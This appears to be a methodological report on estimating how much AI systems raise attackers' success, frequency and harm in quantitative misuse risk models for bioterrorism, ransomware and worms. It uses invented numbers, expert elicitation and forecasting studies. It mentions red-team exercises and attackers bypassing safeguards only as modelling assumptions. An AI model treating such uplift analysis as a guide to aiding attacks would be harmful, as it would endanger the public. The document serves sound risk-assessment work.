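# Evidence requirements for estimating AI misuse uplift in risk models

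## Uplift parameters and the evidence behind them

A quantitative risk model of AI misuse estimates how much harm people could do with the help of an AI system. It combines the number of people or groups who might attempt a given kind of attack, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. The result is a figure in dollars or deaths per year, which a developer or regulator can compare with other risks or with a limit set in advance.

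Most safety testing of AI systems stops short of such a figure. It measures what a system can do, for instance how many hacking exercises it solves. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities and none for the risk itself. Their alternative borrows from older safety-critical industries, where analysts multiply how often a dangerous sequence of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and the harm if it does. For misuse they split the first term in two, since an AI system might tempt new people into attacking and might also let existing attackers work faster. That gives four factors:

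**expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success**

"Expected" here means the average over many imagined years, so a rare catastrophe can have a large expected harm even though it doesn't happen in most years.

### Where AI enters the formula

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each attempt four intrusions a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $200,000. That makes 400 attempts, 20 successes and $4 million of expected harm. If an AI system doubles the groups' chance of success and changes nothing else, successes rise to 40 and expected harm to $8 million. Doubling any other factor would also double the expected harm, because the formula multiplies the factors together.

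| Invented case | Actors | Attempts per actor | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 100 | 4 | 5% | $200,000 | $4 million |
| AI doubles the chance of success | 100 | 4 | 10% | $200,000 | $8 million |
| AI doubles the attempts | 100 | 8 | 5% | $200,000 | $8 million |
| AI raises every factor by half | 150 | 6 | 7.5% | $300,000 | about $20 million |

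Increasing all four factors by half multiplies the harm by about five (1.5 to the fourth power), though an increase of that size might look unremarkable on any single factor. Mistakes compound in the same way. If an analyst assumes that AI doubles the chance of success when it actually quadruples it, the final estimate will be half what it should be, however good the evidence on the other factors.

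The probability of success usually breaks down further into the probabilities of each step of an attack. If the 5% came from three steps with chances of 50%, 50% and 20%, an AI system that made the first two steps certain would raise the overall probability to only 20%, because four in five attempts would still fail at the last step. So it matters which step a piece of evidence is about.

### Uplift, baseline and uplift parameter

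Uplift is the change in what an attacker achieves with an AI system, compared with the same attacker without it. The baseline is the value of a quantity when the attacker has other tools, such as web search, but not the AI system. An uplift parameter is a number used in a risk model to represent the uplift on one quantity. In the second row of the table, the baseline chance of success is 5%, and the uplift parameter is a factor of two.

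These definitions use different baselines. Murray, Barrett and colleagues compare against an attacker who makes little or no use of any AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Read literally, those tools include AI systems that competitors have already released, so the same product could show a large uplift against the first baseline and almost none against the second.

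Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, reserves it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the gain of one model version over another. That last kind of figure cannot go into the formula, because it compares two model versions and does not measure how much AI helps an attacker.

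*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group would start an epidemic. It compares a baseline with a hypothetical future in which AI systems coach people through laboratory work and attack planning. Only two of the model's six parameters differ between these scenarios, but they change the result substantially. The first is the share of people able to make a virus, which rises from about 1% to about 11% among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. The second is the share of capable people who would try in a given year, which doubles in two of the model's three groups. The population size, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic and the number of deaths an epidemic would cause are the same in both scenarios.

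Those changes raise the estimate roughly sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and supplied their own values; their medians for the two figures were 0.1% and 0.6%. This agreement gives the estimates some support, but the reviewers had Righetti's analysis as a starting point, and Righetti's own 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%.

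The two parameters also differ in what evidence could be gathered for them. Righetti defines the 10-point rise in ability as the result of a hypothetical randomized trial that would give some graduates the AI system, withhold it from others, and compare how many in each group succeed. Such a trial could not measure how many people would decide to attempt mass murder. Analysts have to estimate that number from case histories, comparisons with other crimes, and judgment.

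Leaving a factor unchanged is also an assumption about uplift. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models the chance of success as a function of the time an attacker invests, with one curve for a world with the AI assistant and another for a world without it. It also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, which in effect sets the uplift on attempts to 1 (no change). A reviewer could reasonably ask for evidence for that assumption too.

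There is some reason to doubt that models of cyberattack risk can safely hold any factor fixed. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models using the four-factor structure. They distinguish efficacy uplift (attacks succeed more often), volume uplift (attackers launch more attacks) and target uplift (attackers reach larger or better-defended victims). Across the nine models, all four factors contributed to the increase in risk and none dominated. However, the models rest largely on estimates, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

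Murray, Quarks and colleagues argue that even numbers too uncertain to act on are worth publishing, because they let experts find the exact point where they disagree, which a phrase like "significant uplift" does not. These disagreements can be large. Righetti's review of earlier work on terrorism notes that experts with similar models have reached vastly different conclusions, for example on nuclear terrorism. The argument for publishing seems right, but only if each number comes with its evidence. Two analysts who put the uplift on success at 2 and at 6 can make progress if one relied on a test score and the other on a trial, but not if both simply wrote down a figure.

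### Four kinds of evidence

Expert judgment is the most flexible source because one can ask experts about any parameter, including those that no experiment could measure. Expert elicitation is a more disciplined form of it that uses a structured procedure to obtain numerical estimates with ranges from several experts. Expert judgment is direct evidence only of what informed people believe, and how well those beliefs match what attackers would actually do with an AI system can only be inferred.

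A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score AI systems. It becomes a benchmark proxy when an analyst uses the score to infer an uplift parameter that the benchmark does not measure. The score is a direct and repeatable observation of the system working alone. No attacker takes part, so the benchmark does not show whether a person could use the system's ability or needed the help.

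In a red-team exercise, testers act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the AI system or use it to break into a simulated target. The score is either specialists' rating of what the testers produce or the testers' success against the target. The result shows what those testers achieved with a given amount of effort, but not what a less skilled attacker would achieve. It also provides no baseline unless a second group works without the AI system.

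Human uplift trials compare how people with and without AI access perform on the same tasks. A trial is randomized if chance decides who gets access. Uplift is defined by the same comparison, so researchers observe the difference instead of inferring it. They still have to infer that the volunteers resemble attackers and that the tasks resemble an attack. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks the researchers pick.

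Murray, Barrett and colleagues judged reports of real incidents too scarce in 2025 to support quantitative work, though such reports would seem better than any of these sources. An incident with an old model is also weak evidence about a new one. Past incidents are more useful for estimating the baseline, where decades of ordinary crime and terrorism supply some frequencies.

The most relevant evidence of uplift can be impractical to collect for every model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) rates Anthropic's expert uplift trials as the most relevant to risk of the biology indicators it lists, but adds that they are not standardized. Murray, Barrett and colleagues call red-teaming and uplift studies the most comprehensive options but choose benchmarks, because the human studies are expensive, apply to one model and go out of date when the next one arrives. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*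 (2026) proposes that developers monitor uplift with benchmark-based substitutes and add rigorous human studies for the highest-priority scenarios.

Whatever the source, an estimate needs a bridging argument, which is the stated reasoning that leads from what a study measured to the quantity in the formula. The estimate often depends more on this argument than on the study. Murray, Barrett and colleagues, for example, show experts a benchmark task and ask how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to an AI system could develop a certain type of malware if that task were the hardest the system could solve. An analyst can then use any new system's benchmark score to look up a probability. The benchmark supplies only the scale, and every probability on it is an expert judgment, even though it looks like a benchmark result.

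The choice of study matters just as much. The comparison table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists findings that range from no significant uplift to novices who were 4.16 times as accurate with AI. Put into the invented example as uplift on the chance of success, the two ends of that range would give $4 million and almost $17 million. (Treating accuracy on test questions as success in an attack would need a bridging argument of its own, and probably a weak one.)

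### Why a standard would grade its demands

One remedy for this freedom of choice is a consensus standard, which is a published set of requirements. A committee drawn from the interested parties, such as companies, public bodies and independent specialists, agrees on the requirements under fixed procedures, usually after public comment. Reviewers can then check an estimate against the standard instead of relying on personal preference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds that research on evaluating AI still lacks common standards and even a shared vocabulary.

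No single level of rigor suits every uplift parameter and every decision. If the standard required a randomized trial for every parameter, nobody could comply, because no trial can measure how many people would attempt an attack. Even where a trial is possible, months of laboratory work make little sense for a weak system or a first rough estimate. But accepting one expert's opinion everywhere would mean relying on it even when deciding whether to release a system that might put many lives at risk. Evidence tiers address this by defining three levels of rigor, from 1 (least demanding) to 3, each of which specifies the evidence a parameter needs. Unless the standard ties the tier to the decision at stake, however, a developer can meet the lowest tier and advertise compliance.

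Probabilistic risk assessment is the numerical analysis of how reactor accidents might happen and how often. The nuclear industry's standard for it already sets requirements by capability category. The categories differ in how detailed and realistic the analysis is, and in how much it uses information from the plant itself. In *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects Category II, which is current good practice, to suffice for most applications. It accepts Category I for some requirements and warns that certain applications need more than good practice.

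An AI standard can grade its evidence requirements as reactor standards do, but it can't copy their grades, because reactors have an operating record and most AI-assisted attacks do not. Its drafters would have to set the minimum evidence for each parameter at each tier, deciding when a benchmark score is enough, when a test needs human participants, and what to accept when only judgment is available.

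## Specifying the parameter before gathering evidence

A standard cannot set minimum evidence for an uplift parameter until analysts define exactly what the parameter measures. For example, the claim that an AI system doubles an attacker's chance of success does not specify who the attacker is, what counts as success, or what the attacker would have used instead. Each of these choices can change the estimate, and an analyst who delays them until after seeing the results can make the choices that suit those results.

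### The choices that fix the number

**The actor.** In their cyber models, Murray and colleagues place attackers on a five-level scale of operational capacity, from OC1 (amateur hackers) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). Developers' descriptions are looser. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists its members' cyber thresholds. Amazon's refers to a moderately skilled person, such as one with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking, and one of Microsoft's covers "low-to-medium skilled" actors. Even "novice" is vague. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used several novice profiles to represent different threats, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* set a minimum and a maximum for what its non-specialists could know. A risk model about groups raises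 a further question, because *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes uplift in groups as something researchers still need to understand.

Skill with AI is separate from skill at the task. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, participants may not realise that they can upload pictures of their experiments and ask what went wrong. Some studies therefore train all participants to use AI first. If the risk model assumes users who are practised with AI, a trial of untrained users will probably understate the uplift.

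**The task and what counts as success.** The fourfold gain in novices' accuracy mentioned earlier came from computer-based biology tasks. In a laboratory study with 153 participants, AI access did not significantly improve task completion. Both results can be right. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), which discusses both, advises against comparing such figures directly and recommends that future studies separately measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

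An uplift estimate depends on which tools the comparison group has. Suppose (all numbers here are invented) that 5% of attackers succeed with web search alone, 15% with web search and an older free AI system, and 25% with the new system. The new system's uplift is a factor of 5 against the first group and about 1.7 against the second. Which factor belongs in a risk model depends on where the model's baseline came from. A model with a pre-AI baseline, like those of Murray and colleagues, would need the factor of 5. Multiplying its 5% by 1.7 would give about 8%, when the true figure is 25%. Safety frameworks often don't specify the comparison. Of the three cyber thresholds that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* classifies, only Google DeepMind's does ("without generative AI"). The other two are OpenAI's.

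The parameter should name the model version, not just "access to Claude", because measured uplift has differed between versions. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists results from Anthropic's trials in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the comparison group. The ratio was 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and neither of those two results was statistically significant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using the same version for the whole study, since an update halfway through changes what is being tested.

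**Safeguards.** Developers often test a system before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the system's dangerous capabilities, either by bypassing the safeguards or by modifying a downloadable model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* instead multiplies AI-enabled harm by a number that depends on the release conditions. The number is 1 for a public interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for downloadable models. This method makes it easy to count safeguards twice. If participants worked with safeguards switched on, their results already include the reduction, and discounting for safeguards again would understate the risk.

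The uplift a trial measures can depend on its time limit. If a task takes a group ten weeks unaided and five weeks with AI, a six-week trial would show every AI-assisted group succeeding and every other group failing, while a twelve-week trial would show no uplift in the chance of success. The five weeks saved would still matter, but as a reason to expect more attempts per year.

### Ratios, differences and odds

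The last choice is which measure of uplift to use. If the success rate rises from 5% without AI to 25% with it, the difference is 20 percentage points and the risk ratio (the rate with AI divided by the rate without it) is 5. The odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise from 5/95 to 25/75, so the odds ratio is about 6.3. A rise from 50% to 70% is also a difference of 20 points, but its risk ratio is only 1.4 and its odds ratio is about 2.3.

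These descriptions are equivalent only at the study's own baseline, and risk models usually apply the result to attackers with a different one. The table applies the rise from 5% to 25% to three baselines.

| Baseline in the risk model | Applying the risk ratio (5) | Applying the difference (20 points) | Applying the odds ratio (6.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 21% | about 6% |
| 5% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
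| 30% | 150%, which is impossible | 50% | about 73% |

At a baseline of 1%, the difference gives an estimate about four times as high as the risk ratio from the same trial. Nothing in the trial shows which measure stays constant from one group of attackers to another, so the analyst has to argue for one. A study should report at least both success rates, not just a "fivefold uplift", so that a reviewer can calculate all three measures.

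### Efficacy, volume and harm

Murray and colleagues calculate efficacy uplift by dividing the probability of a successful attack with AI by the baseline probability. Volume uplift is the corresponding ratio for the number of attacks:

**volume uplift = (actors × attempts per actor, with AI) ÷ (actors × attempts per actor, at baseline)**

If AI raises the number of groups from 100 to 150 and each group's yearly attempts from four to six, total yearly attempts rise from 400 to 900, a volume uplift of 2.25.

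Whether AI help raises the number of attempts (volume) or their probability of success (efficacy) depends on when an attempt begins. Murray and colleagues sometimes set the probability of success in the preparatory steps to 100% and account for failures there by reducing the number of attempts. In such a model, AI help with finding a target would raise volume. If a trial scored participants from the planning stage onwards, the same help would raise measured efficacy, and a risk model that used both numbers would count it twice.

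A risk model can also overestimate successful attacks if it assumes that newcomers drawn in by AI succeed as often as existing attackers. Suppose that 100 existing groups make four attempts each, and that AI doubles their chance of success from 5% to 10%. Another 50 less able groups start attacking because of AI, also making four attempts each, and succeed 2% of the time. Multiplying the original 20 successes by an efficacy uplift of 2 and a volume uplift of 1.5 gives 60 successes. The correct total is 44, with 40 from the existing groups and 4 from the newcomers. Modelers therefore have to specify whether the parameter describes existing attackers or everyone who attacks once AI is available.

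The change in harm per success needs its own parameter, since it can move in the opposite direction from efficacy. A gang that succeeds in 5% of attacks on small firms, at $200,000 each, causes $10,000 of expected harm per attempt. If AI leads it to attack large firms, it might succeed only 2% of the time but cause $2 million of damage per success, or $40,000 per attempt. Expected harm per attempt then quadruples, even though the efficacy uplift is only 0.4. Murray and colleagues found no simple equation for this shift towards larger targets and compared paired scenarios instead. In biology, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adopts an OpenAI study's distinction between increased access to known threats and help in creating novel or more harmful ones, and a trial built around a known agent tests only the first.

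Human uplift trials work well for estimating efficacy, because researchers can give people a task and count who completes it. They are much less useful for the other factors. They cannot show whether access to AI would lead anyone to attempt an attack, because the researchers assign the task. They can measure how much time AI saves, which gives an upper limit on how many more attempts an attacker could make, but fear of the police and a lack of infrastructure also constrain real attackers. Trials are poorly suited to estimating harm because it depends on the victims, who do not take part.

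Expert judgment is least reliable for numbers of actors and amounts of harm. The nine human experts in Murray and colleagues' study disagreed much more about these quantities than about probabilities, though this is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. A standard therefore has to set minimum evidence for each parameter rather than for "uplift" in general.

### Novices or experts

Specialists disagree about whose uplift matters most. The main argument for focusing on novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, 50,000 of whom have advanced training in the relevant biology, and one person in a million would attempt mass murder if able. That gives about 50 would-be attackers without the training and 0.05 with it, a ratio of a thousand to one, so a small uplift to novices could add more risk than a large uplift to experts. Developers mostly follow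 this view. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' cyber thresholds focus largely on low-skilled actors, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that major developers released some models with heightened safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

People who would measure uplift to experts first argue that malicious intent is not spread evenly across skill levels. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had graduate degrees, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher. Proponents of this approach also argue that someone who knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer will benefit from a better AI system before a beginner does, so a developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial may learn of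 the risk too late.

Chan and colleagues give some support to the second view, suggesting that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. Experts in the field would mostly gain speed and breadth. States might gain little in relative terms, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms because of their staff and laboratories. In Murray and colleagues' cyber models, AI does not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more, although most of those estimates came from language models playing the part of experts.

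Much of this dispute comes from comparing ratios. Suppose novices make 1,000 attempts and AI raises their success rate from 0.1% to 1%, while experts make 10 attempts and AI raises theirs from 40% to 50%. AI then adds nine successes among novices and one among experts. If an expert's success does twenty times as much harm as a novice's, experts account for more than two thirds of the added harm, even though their risk ratio is 1.25 and the novices' is 10. Which group matters more therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts and the harm per success, and no uplift trial measures either.

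A risk model should have separate parameters for beginners and people with some relevant training, and add up the harm from both groups. Chan and colleagues likewise ask evaluators to report uplift separately by user group and level of expertise. If a developer can run only one trial and wants early warning, people with some relevant training are probably the better choice. Applying the result to beginners would then require an argument that it carries over to them.

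### Measuring the person and the AI together

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a common measure, "harmful capability uplift", which divides the performance of people with AI by the performance of people with only conventional tools. When performance is measured as the success rate, this is the risk ratio.

More distinctively, the proposal calls for three test conditions: people with ordinary tools, people with the AI system, and the AI system alone. Suppose the success rates are 20%, 50% and 60%. Harmful capability uplift is 2.5, but people with the AI do worse than the AI alone. An attacker who learned to let the AI work alone might reach 60%, so a risk model that used 50% could underestimate the risk. Evaluators would miss this gap if they didn't test the AI alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* included an AI-only condition and a group of experts.

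*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also argues that a ratio has no units and so allows comparison across tasks that use different scores. This seems to overstate what a ratio of scores can show. If a written plan's quality score rises from 40 to 60, the ratio is 1.5, but the chance of a successful attack may not have changed if success needs a score of 80. Ratios of success rates also have a ceiling, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. The proposal gives 5 as an example of the smallest uplift worth worrying about, but no system can reach 5 on a task that more than 20% of people complete unaided. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% would therefore meet the threshold, while a rise from 50% to 90% would not.

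When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite. The proposal treats this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That is a sensible warning, but the formula can't use an infinite value, and in a small study the result may be due to chance. If the true baseline success rate were 14%, a comparison group of 20 people would still produce no successes about one time in twenty.

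### A specification sheet

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives reviewers a fill-in-the-blank sentence covering the population and task, the AI access, the size of the effect, the outcome, the comparison and the period. A result that can't be stated in this form is usually overstated. It is also useful to fill in the same blanks before the study, with a few more added for the risk model. Here is a sheet for an invented parameter in a model of ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment.

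| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Parameter | Efficacy uplift on one step: gaining administrator control of a small company's network |
| Actor | Existing criminal groups of two to four people at level OC2, one above amateur; they can run published hacking tools but not write new ones |
| Skill with AI | One day of training on the system, with practice on similar tasks |
| Start of an attempt | The group has chosen a company and has no access to its network |
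| Success | Administrator control for one hour without the defenders removing the group |
| Comparison tools | Web search and published hacking tools, with no generative AI |
| AI system | One named version, unchanged throughout, able to run commands on the group's computers |
| Safeguards | Off; the risk model accounts for them in a separate factor |
| Time allowed | Five working days |
| Measure | Success rates with and without AI, and the risk ratio with its 95% interval |
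| Baseline in the risk model | 20%, from incidents before attackers used AI widely |
| Not covered | New groups that AI tempts into crime, the number of attempts, later steps of the attack, the size of the ransom |

The evidence must then supply the two percentages in this sentence: for OC2 groups attacking a small company's network, the chance of gaining control changed from __% with web search and published tools to __% with five days' access to the named system.

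## Using expert judgment

A panel of experts could estimate both of those percentages within a few weeks, without anyone attacking a network. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, write that elicitation is usually needed when data are absent or uninformative but someone still has to make a critical decision. Most uplift parameters fit that description. The simplest method is to ask one knowledgeable person, but *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022) identifies both listening to a single expert and using group processes that force a consensus as sources of serious problems.

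### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues wrote *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* for conservation and natural resource management. Murray and colleagues used the same protocol with their cybersecurity experts.

In the first stage, each expert reads the specification and the available evidence, then answers four questions alone. For the invented ransomware parameter above, a facilitator could ask the experts to imagine 100 criminal groups at level OC2, each with five days' access to the AI system:

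1. What is the lowest number of groups that could plausibly gain control of the network?
2. What is the highest number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, in percent, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts give the limits before their best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it and give ranges that are too narrow. The fourth question means experts don't have to imagine a range they are exactly 90% confident in. For the probability of a single event, such as a major attack next year, IDEA uses only the first three questions.

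The facilitator then circulates the answers without names, and the experts discuss why they differ. Suppose three experts gave best guesses between 20 and 30 and a fourth said 70. The fourth may have pictured an AI system that runs commands on the group's computers, as the specification says, while the others pictured a chatbot that only gives advice. The experts don't have to agree. Each answers the four questions again in private, which makes it easier to change an answer without embarrassment or to keep an unpopular one.

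Here are four invented second-round answers.

| Expert | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Stated confidence | Range rescaled to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 35 | 75% | 17 to 65 |
| B | 25 | 55 | 35 | 60% | 20 to 65 |
| C | 30 | 70 | 50 | 90% | 30 to 70 |
| D | 15 | 45 | 30 | 50% | 3 to 57 |
| Average | | | 37.5 | | about 18 to 64 |

The last column rescales each range to 90% confidence. The analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90 and divides by the stated confidence, so Expert A's distances of 15 and 25 become 18 and 30. Averaging across the experts gives a success rate of 37.5% with AI. The risk ratio against the specified baseline of 20% is about 1.9, and the averaged limits correspond to ratios of 0.9 and 3.2. The panel expects AI to help but has not ruled out that it makes no difference.

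Averaging the limits of experts' ranges can hide disagreement. If one expert says 5 to 15 and another says 60 to 80, the average is roughly 33 to 48, which overlaps neither expert's range. An analyst can avoid this by running the risk model once with each expert's numbers and showing how far apart the results are.

### Test questions and Cooke's method

A plain average of experts' estimates gives an overconfident expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, instead weights experts by their performance on test questions whose answers the facilitator knows and the experts don't.

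For each test question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance respectively that the truth lies below it. If the expert's stated chances are right, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. The calibration score is the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least as far from these shares as the expert's. To calculate it, the analyst computes

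**2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)**

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of answers that fell in each of the four intervals and p is the expected share. The analyst then looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. For the first, the four intervals contain 0, 5, 4 and 1 of the true answers, which gives a calibration score of about 0.68. The second gives ranges that are much too narrow, so the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3 and the score is about 0.002. Cooke's method bases each expert's weight on the calibration score multiplied by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Even if the second expert's narrowness score were three times the first's, the second expert would receive less than 1% of the total weight. Analysts can also set a cutoff below which an expert's weight is zero.

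Weighting experts by performance doesn't always change the estimate much. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, revisited a study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level. For 2050 under high warming, the performance-weighted median was close to the equal-weight median.

Test questions that resemble the parameter are harder to find. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 participants estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and the researchers could score the answers once the events had happened. But no one will ever observe the true success rate of a thousand ransomware gangs with a particular AI system. The closest substitutes are probably questions about the results of uplift trials that the experts haven't seen, since answering them requires the same kind of reasoning about people and AI.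 Questions about last year's crime statistics would mostly test memory.

### Forecasting a laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a test, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The institute surveyed 77 people before the results came in from the 153-person laboratory trial mentioned earlier. The trial gave novices three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus and compared those who had only the internet with those who also had language models. The forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three tasks. Thirty of the 77 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects.

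| Group | Internet only | With language models | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 30 biosecurity experts (median) | between the other groups | between the other groups | |
| 17 virology experts (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecaster expected language models to more than double the success rate, and chance is unlikely to explain such a large error. If the true success rate with language models had been even the 16% that superforecasters predicted, there would have been less than a 1% chance of seeing as few successes as the trial did in a group of about 77 people.

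These results do not establish that a standard should prefer superforecasters to virologists. The groups were small, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was significant at the 5% level, although the order of the groups stayed the same in more than three quarters of their resampled data sets. The ranking also depends on the parameter. Virologists were furthest off on both success rates, but the ratio of their two medians, 1.3, was the closest to the observed ratio of 0.8. (A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to the ratios that individuals had in mind.) An analyst who needed the risk ratio would therefore have done best with the virologists. This is a good reason to ask experts for both success rates instead of only the uplift.

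Forecasters in the survey also estimated how a trial result would change the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 5% of novices succeeded without language models and 25% with them, the median forecast for an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold difference in success rate went with about twice the risk.

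One way to make sense of those numbers is to suppose that novices account for one third of the risk and that the rest, such as laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, stays the same. Multiplying one third of 0.3% by five and adding the unchanged two thirds gives 0.7%. For a trial in which 50% succeeded, the same assumption gives 1.2%, and the median forecast was 1.3%. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but the example shows why an analyst shouldn't multiply total risk by an uplift factor that applies to only some of the attackers.

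Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's result and each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Opinions also moved much closer together. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, the middle half of the forecasts of success with language models ran from 6% to 7.5%. The group's median had just been wrong by a factor of five, so a risk model that used this narrow spread as its uncertainty range would be badly overconfident. Parry and colleagues note that AI systems' benchmark scores have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

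They also scored everyone on 12 questions with known outcomes. The top fifth were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of outbreak risk in the first survey was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full sample. Using only this group's forecasts would have lowered the estimate by 40%, but the top-fifth cutoff was arbitrary and nobody can check which figure was closer to the truth.

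### Two risk models built on judgment

Righetti's bioterrorism model shows how much judgment can go into one number. To estimate the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus without AI help, he looked at three kinds of evidence. One was an earlier panel of 12 experts, who put novices' chance of success at 0 to 5%. Another was error rates from other technical work, such as surgery, which suggested about 0.02%, but he treated that figure only as a rough check.

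The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the third source, a survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. In the answers Righetti used, the median chance of success was 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. He combined these with estimates of how long attackers would persist and got about 1%, the value he adopted. Most of that 1% came from the few who would keep trying for at least a year, so an AI system would have to speed novices up greatly to help the many who give up sooner.

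Righetti also warns against multiplying the probabilities of steps as if the steps were independent. People who succeed at a difficult laboratory task are probably more capable or persistent than average, which makes them more likely to succeed at the next stage. Suppose half of all attackers have an 80% chance at every step and the other half have a 20% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. The true share who complete all three steps is 26%, because nearly all the successes come from the capable half. The question about the second step should therefore cover only people who have already passed the first. He made that adjustment by judgment to keep the model simple.

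The eleven reviewers of Righetti's model followed a routine similar to IDEA. They gave ranges for each parameter, saw the overall estimate the model produced from them, and could give a different one if they distrusted it. They later read a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own. Righetti showed them his draft first, accepting some anchoring in exchange for better-informed answers.

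The close agreement on overall risk also hides a disagreement about uplift. Righetti estimated that the AI scenario would raise the number of people able to make a virus from 89,000 to 981,000, an elevenfold increase. The median subject expert estimated an increase from 75,000 to 350,000, less than fivefold. Under a standard that required review of only the final risk figure, reviewers would miss this disagreement.

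Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, applied a similar approach to malicious programs that spread from computer to computer and destroy or lock data. They identified one main bottleneck, developing "elite exploits", their term for tools that break into widely used software without the victim doing anything. In their uplift scenario, a study shows that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop such a tool in three months of full-time work. The scenario assumes freely downloadable AI models without safeguards.

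Cybersecurity experts and superforecasters then estimated the risk in two ways. In a model that multiplied attackers' capability, willingness and damage, the scenario added roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. When the respondents estimated the overall risk directly, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and median total damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The two methods measure slightly different things, since the model counted only the first major attack, but both results suggest that the uplift would matter a great deal.

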